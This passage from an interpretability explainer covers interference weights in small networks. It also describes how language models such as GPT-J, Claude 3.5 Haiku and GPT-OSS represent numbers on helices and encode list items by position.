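Only the connections on the diagonal are useful. The other nonzero entries are interference weights, which exist because three features had to pass through two dimensions. The strongest connection from legal text leads to "return", a word from programming, so the network handles legal text correctly only if other paths suppress that word. With a third dimension, the network could keep the diagonal and set everything else to zero.

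Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this effect in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, by reinterpreting the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They treated the model as a set of simple circuits that should each pass one feature through unchanged, rather than asking how a narrow layer stores features. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the model has 10,000 virtual weights, but only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are wanted. If all the feature directions have length 1, the bound on overlaps that Shi and colleagues review implies that the other 9,900 weights have a typical size of at least 0.2.

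The note gives two main definitions of an interference weight. One compares the actual weight with the weight an ideal, uncrowded network would have. The other depends on whether removing the weight makes the loss worse. The two definitions can classify the same weight differently, and both take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

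Training a second copy from different random starting weights helped distinguish the wanted weights from the interference weights. The wanted weights were large in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple model, picking the largest weights would also have identified the wanted ones.

That shortcut failed in a second model, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions and circuits that mixed several features with different strengths. In that model, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary, but the small example above shows how such an overlap can arise. In it, the wanted connection from legal text to "hereby" is weaker than two unwanted ones.

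### Interference in a one-layer language model

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured these connections in a model trained on real text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output using a larger set of rarely active features. They then wrote out the connections between tokens, positions, features and predictions, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

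They scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, averaged over the training text. Helpfulness measures how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any prediction is for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because other paths outweigh it, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the token's most effective weights. The example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features, because the connection runs directly from a token to a prediction.

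Across the model, large weights could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. In each family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. But among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed.

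Some connections were misleading for another reason. One feature activates on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second set of position weights, which runs through the attention layer, almost cancels them. The feature gets its signal from earlier code tokens, while negative weights from other kinds of white space stop it from activating there. Reading any one of these sets of weights alone would give the wrong explanation.

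Removing interference still left a large circuit. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% would take about 45 million. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model would look simpler if described in terms such as languages or parts of speech. It is therefore hard to attribute all of the difficulty to shared dimensions.

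### Writing facts by hand

Researchers can test whether they understand a mechanism by trying to build it. In a public challenge from 2026 on stored facts, entrants must write a network's weights without gradient descent or any other general-purpose search. The network reads two tokens and outputs a label. The labels are random, so the network can only memorise them. Each fact is like an AND of two tokens, and the networks store more labels than they could if each label needed its own neuron.

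The organisers' own method gives each label a set of neurons that must be inactive whenever that label is correct. Suppose label X has neurons 1, 2 and 3, label Y has neurons 3, 4 and 5, and each neuron has a weight of −1 to its labels. If an input for X activates neuron 4 at 0.7 and neuron 5 at 0.2, X scores 0 and Y scores −0.9, so the network picks X. The exact activations don't matter as long as every wrong label has at least one active neuron. The ReLU makes this possible by keeping the correct label's neurons at exactly zero.

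At 90% accuracy, the number of facts the hand-written networks stored grew with network size almost as fast as in trained networks, but was 9.7 times smaller. When the organisers kept the hand-written input weights and trained only the output weights, the networks stored 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained ones, so the hand-written output weights accounted for a factor of about 2.8 and the input weights for the rest. When every answer had to be right, the fully hand-written networks fell further behind as they grew, and at one size they stored about 27 times fewer facts than trained networks.

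Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) came somewhat closer on a related task, with constructed MLPs that stored a sixth to a tenth as many facts as trained ones. Its construction needs a number of weights proportional to F log F to store F facts. Adler and Shavit's lower bound has the same form for a similar reason. Picking out one of F answers takes log F bits, and the weights have to store that many bits for each fact.

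AI agents have since found constructions for the challenge that store about as many facts as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. A method that stores fewer facts than the trained network is missing something, but one that stores as many may still work differently. The organisers have therefore set the agents the harder task of finding constructions whose weights and activations also look like those of trained networks.

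### Which steps of the analysis fail

Nanda and colleagues could rewrite the output weights of their addition network as waves and read off the algorithm. When features share dimensions, reading weights directly is unreliable, because other paths may always outweigh the connection with the largest weight. Sorting weights by their effect helps, but the description then depends on the text used to measure that effect. A connection that does nothing on ordinary text could still matter on an unusual input, and Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

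**Treating a nonzero connection as part of the algorithm** fails for the same reason. In a network compiled by Tracr, two variables are connected because the program uses that connection. In a crowded stream, almost every pair of features is connected, whether or not the algorithm uses the connection. One weight can also belong to several circuits. In an example from Olah and colleagues, two features share a dimension in opposite directions and both have to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so it makes no sense to divide it between them.

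**Proving that a description is complete** becomes much harder. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run them all. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, there are 166 million ways for three to be active and about 3 × 10²³ ways for ten. Nobody can check all of these, so a proof has to limit the interference for every combination at once. This is far stricter than limiting it in the typical case, as the results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues showed. ARC thinks that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become fairly easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions, and its 432-parameter network shows that this is still far off.

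Other steps need only approximate separation. A researcher can still detect an on-or-off feature if the interference is smaller than the gap between its two values. Tracing how a network handles a single input also remains useful, because connections from features that are inactive on that input don't affect the output. Anthropic's researchers began studying models one prompt at a time mainly to avoid interference weights.

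Researchers can test what a feature does by removing it, provided its direction overlaps little with the others. In 1,000 dimensions, deleting one random direction typically reduces the reading of any other feature by about 0.1%, so a large change in behaviour probably comes from the deleted feature itself. But deleting 100 random directions at once would weaken every other feature by about 10%, and a drop in performance could then come from damage to features the researchers meant to leave alone.

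## Which findings from small networks hold in language models

Overlapping features make weights hard to read directly, but researchers can still use probes and interventions to detect a feature or remove its direction. This suggests the hypothesis that the form of a representation, such as numbers arranged on a circle, can also be found in a language model, because it takes up only a few directions. Readings of single neurons and complete descriptions of circuits should carry over less well.

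Arithmetic is a good test because researchers know how a small network adds and can look for the same method in language models. Nanda's 2022 guess that the trigonometry would not generalise to other problems was reasonable, since angles suit the wrap-around numbers of modular addition and ordinary numbers don't wrap around. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) shows how closely a network's Fourier components are tied to its task. In networks trained on modular addition and subtraction, five Fourier components of the MLP's activity were enough to preserve the solution, and the networks depended on them. The researchers did not expect the same components in a network that finds the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on the numbers' order by size.

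### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the circles in three open language models that added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 problems right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the residual stream at a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A wave with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with period 10 follows the last digit. A cosine and a sine together trace a circle, which the linear term a stretches into a helix. Since sin(πa) is zero for every whole number, only eight of the nine functions contribute, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's residual stream.

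The helix was tested by running GPT-J on a problem such as 12 + 30 and replacing its activations at the first number with the helix's values for another number, such as 45. The test measured how much this raised the score of the new answer, 75.

| What replaced the activations | Rise in the new answer's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-J's real activations for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
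| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activations. It did better than the nine directions of greatest variation, so looking only for the largest patterns in the activations would have missed part of what GPT-J uses to add. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing everything in the stream at that position.

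The helix's components were mostly at right angles to each other, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not measure how much those components overlap with features unrelated to numbers. Their method should work even if the overlap is large. The fit uses 100 numbers at once, so an association peculiar to one number, such as 13 with bad luck, mostly averages out. If such disturbances are unrelated from one number to the next, they cause an error in a wave's fitted direction that is only about a seventh of their own size. Deleting nine directions out of 4,096 also lowers the reading of a randomly oriented feature by only about 0.2%.

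Circles may also help a model represent numbers in a noisy residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and tried to add by moving along it. The line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers up to 100 this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. They suggest that the circles work like an error-correcting code.

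### How GPT-J adds

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J has four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

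The pattern of GPT-J's mistakes supports this account. Suppose each answer's score is an equally weighted sum of cosines, one for each period, as in the modular addition network.

| Error in the answer | Sum of four cosines |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 5 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 3.31 |

An answer that is off by 10 is the closest to the right one, because three of the four waves have the same value for both. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 73.6% were off by exactly 10. Failing to carry could also cause such errors, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the errors arise in the last step.

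The circuit is small relative to the model. Twenty attention heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of all 448, and 11 MLP layers accounted for 95% of the effect of all 28. With about 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest held at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the problems.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a formula that has a linear term and four waves for each of a, b and a + b, which takes 27 fitted numbers per neuron. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas' values kept about 75% of the performance. These formulas are longer than the single-frequency ones for the modular addition network. They also appear to lose more performance, though the two studies measured the loss differently.

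The third step is the largest gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation. They point out that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. That network had dimensions to spare, so the gap in language models is weak evidence that shared dimensions are the cause. Yip and colleagues later explained the corresponding step in some one-layer networks, whose MLPs approximate an integral.

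The account also fits some models and tasks better than others. The helix for a + b explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J, perhaps because Llama's neurons multiply two signals and GPT-J's do not. In GPT-J, the helix recovered 95% of the effect of the real activations for subtracting 23 but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5. It did worse than the directions of greatest variation on multiplication, division by 5 and solving x − a = 0. Nanda's guess was too pessimistic about ordinary addition but seems more accurate for other kinds of arithmetic.

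### Lookup tables in Claude 3.5 Haiku

By contrast, a review of Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes addition in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a set of learned shortcuts, not a standard algorithm. Some features work like entries in a lookup table. For example, one activates when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

This feature would activate for both 16 + 29 and 36 + 59, whose sums, 45 and 95, share only their last digit. A lookup table of last digits therefore explains only part of how Haiku calculates the answer.

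The researchers traced which features influenced each other on a given prompt, and tested such traces by suppressing or strengthening features. The traces do not explain what determines which tokens attention heads attend to. Anthropic describes the method as revealing part of what happens. This is a weaker result than the percentages for GPT-J.

The lookup table and the helix could be two descriptions of similar computations. Any rule that depends only on a last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, plus a constant. A feature for "6 and 9" can therefore be built from waves of the two numbers and their products. It would be active on about 2% of pairs of last digits, while the waves are used for every pair. Anthropic's method is designed to find rarely active features, so it should favour table entries over waves. But the two studies used different models, and Haiku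 may add differently. Nikankin and colleagues, whose work Kantamneni and Tegmark discuss, argue that language models do arithmetic using many heuristics in particular neurons rather than a single algorithm.

As with modular addition, the amount of crowding depends on what one counts as a feature. Counting table entries gives 55 features, one for each unordered pair of last digits, and these could easily share dimensions. If the waves are the features instead, there are far fewer of them, and they are dense.

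### When the waves are there but unreadable

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied many more models, measuring how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 varied at each period. Every model they examined, including Transformers, recurrent language models and older word embeddings, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Raw counts of how often each number appears in the training text had the same peaks.

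A peak therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything useful about remainders. Suppose an embedding represents each two-digit number by the sum of its digits. Averaged over all numbers with the same last digit, this sum rises steadily as the last digit goes from 0 to 9, then drops back and rises again, which produces a peak at period 10. But 19, 28, 37 and 91 all have the sum 10, so the last digit can't be recovered from it. Fu and colleagues proved that a linear probe can read remainders only if there is a peak, but that even an arbitrarily large peak doesn't guarantee that it can.

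A real case comes from models with about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Probes predicted each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, with a score of 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction.

| Model | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
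| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a larger peak at period 10 than the Transformer, but numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the relevant directions that the groups for different digits overlapped. This qualifies the hypothesis. A pattern can still be readable when other features overlap with it, but it must stand out from the other variation in some direction. Adding residual connections like a transformer's was enough to make the LSTM's remainders readable.

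Fu and colleagues changed the training text instead of the activations. When they replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the Transformer kept its peaks, but the probes did no better than chance. When each passage contained only one number, the score for the last digit was 45. Much of the structure therefore comes from the words around numbers, and some comes from other numbers nearby. These experiments show where the representation comes from, but not how a model uses it to add.

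Two findings from the small networks did not hold in the language models. In the networks trained on modular addition, the frequencies depended on the random starting weights, but all the language models had the same periods, which match base ten. In the Transformer trained on text, the peaks and the probe scores rose smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

Training on addition alone helps to explain the periods. With numbers of up to nine digits, each token holds up to three digits, so every token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on this task, and the models developed readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 with both training algorithms. When every number fitted in one token, the model did not have to work with remainders, and the probes stayed near chance. In this setting, one algorithm produced peaks at unrelated periods.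 With the other, the model eventually generalised from only one of two random starts.

### From reversing lists to language models

The second case is about the order of items. A network that reverses a list must represent which letter is in each position. If it only summed the letter and position vectors, the lists Q M and M Q would have the same representation.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks multiply the two instead. In a tiny example, Q is 1, M is 2, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives (1, 2) for Q M and (2, 1) for M Q. The full formula is

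W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for an item, called a filler, and rᵢ is the vector for its position, called a role. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the total into a vector of the network's size.

McCoy and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. The first half of each network compressed the list into 64 numbers, and the second half produced the reversed list from them. The researchers fitted the formula to those numbers, then gave its output to the second half in place of the originals. With roles that count positions from both ends, the networks still reversed at least 99.98% of lists correctly. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first.

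These networks had little room to spare. There are 26 × 6 = 156 combinations of a letter and a position, so if each combination is a feature, their directions must overlap in 64 dimensions. The features just fit if they are instead described as six slots of ten numbers, which take 60 dimensions, because the networks read each letter as ten numbers. In either case, the formula doesn't require right angles. A linear calculation can recover the items exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

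### The same formula in seven language models

McCoy and colleagues first looked at the full stop after a list of three to five nouns, where a language model might gather information about the whole list. In seven models, a separately trained decoder could usually reconstruct more than 85% of the lists exactly from the model's vector at the full stop. It did about as well with the vector calculated with the formula. This shows that the model's vector contains the list in the form the formula describes, but the decoder was not part of the language model, so the model might not use the information.

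On more complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate with vectors built from the formula than with the model's real vectors. At the middle layer of the open model GPT-OSS-20b, it scored 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the real ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors fit the formula only approximately. Interference from other features could also explain the gap, because the formula includes the items and their positions but leaves out everything else in the residual stream.

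A stronger test used GPT-OSS's own answers on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar. The code task includes functions that reverse a list, which is also the small network's task. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the varying part of the prompt at all 25 layers and let the model answer. They also edited single items by subtracting the formula's vector for one combination and adding its vector for another.

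| Test | List-reversing networks | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the formula | at least 99.98% in the ten recurrent networks | within 2.36% of the model's own accuracy |
| Edits that changed the answer as intended | nearly all | 90.3% on average, over 31 kinds of edit |
| Two combinations the formula had never seen | 92–100% | 94–100% on five tasks, 43% on arithmetic |

The last row matters because a flexible enough formula could store a separate vector for every combination without multiplying anything. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when fitting, such as C in third place. If the network had no system for combining items with positions, the best strategy for two unseen combinations would be to guess which item goes where, which works half the time. Arithmetic scored 43%, no better than guessing.

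The formula can reproduce GPT-OSS's arithmetic on familiar combinations, but this doesn't show that the model builds its vectors by a general rule. A possible reason is that digits, unlike interchangeable symbols, are related to each other in ways the formula has no term for, such as the rotation between 3 and 4 on a helix.

The description of GPT-OSS is also much longer. It uses 3,771 roles for the code task, compared with 21 for the small networks, because a role in GPT-OSS depends on both the item's position and the position of the token that carries information about it. McCoy and colleagues chose these roles by hand for each task. When they edited only the item's own token, swapping one item for another still mostly worked, but moving an item to a new position worked much less often. Information about structure is therefore spread over many tokens. The formula also doesn't explain how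 GPT-OSS computes these vectors.

### Which parts of the hypothesis hold

Both cases support the first half of the hypothesis, as long as the pattern stands out in some direction. The evidence on list structure is especially relevant because the small networks were already crowded, so the finding didn't depend on spare dimensions.

The second half is too strong. The wave formulas for GPT-J's neurons were less accurate but still useful, and the unexplained step in its circuit was once unexplained in the small network too. None of these studies varied superposition pressure while keeping everything else the same. GPT-J also differs from the modular addition network in its depth, its training data and the number of tasks it performs, any of which could make its neurons and circuits harder to describe.

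| Finding in small networks | What it needs | What researchers saw in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers lie on circles | Directions in which the waves stand out | Readable in Transformers, with periods that match base ten; unreadable in an LSTM |
| The network adds by combining angles | Circles for both numbers and their sum, and a step that connects them | Circles for the sum in three models, weakest in Llama; connecting step unknown |
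| Each neuron follows a short formula | Neurons that use few waves | Longer formulas in GPT-J, with about 75% of the performance |
| Generalisation comes suddenly | A training set small enough to memorise first | Smooth growth of number structure during training on text |
| Items and positions combine by multiplication | Position vectors that are linearly independent, or nearly so | Good fit in GPT-OSS, but no general rule found for arithmetic |
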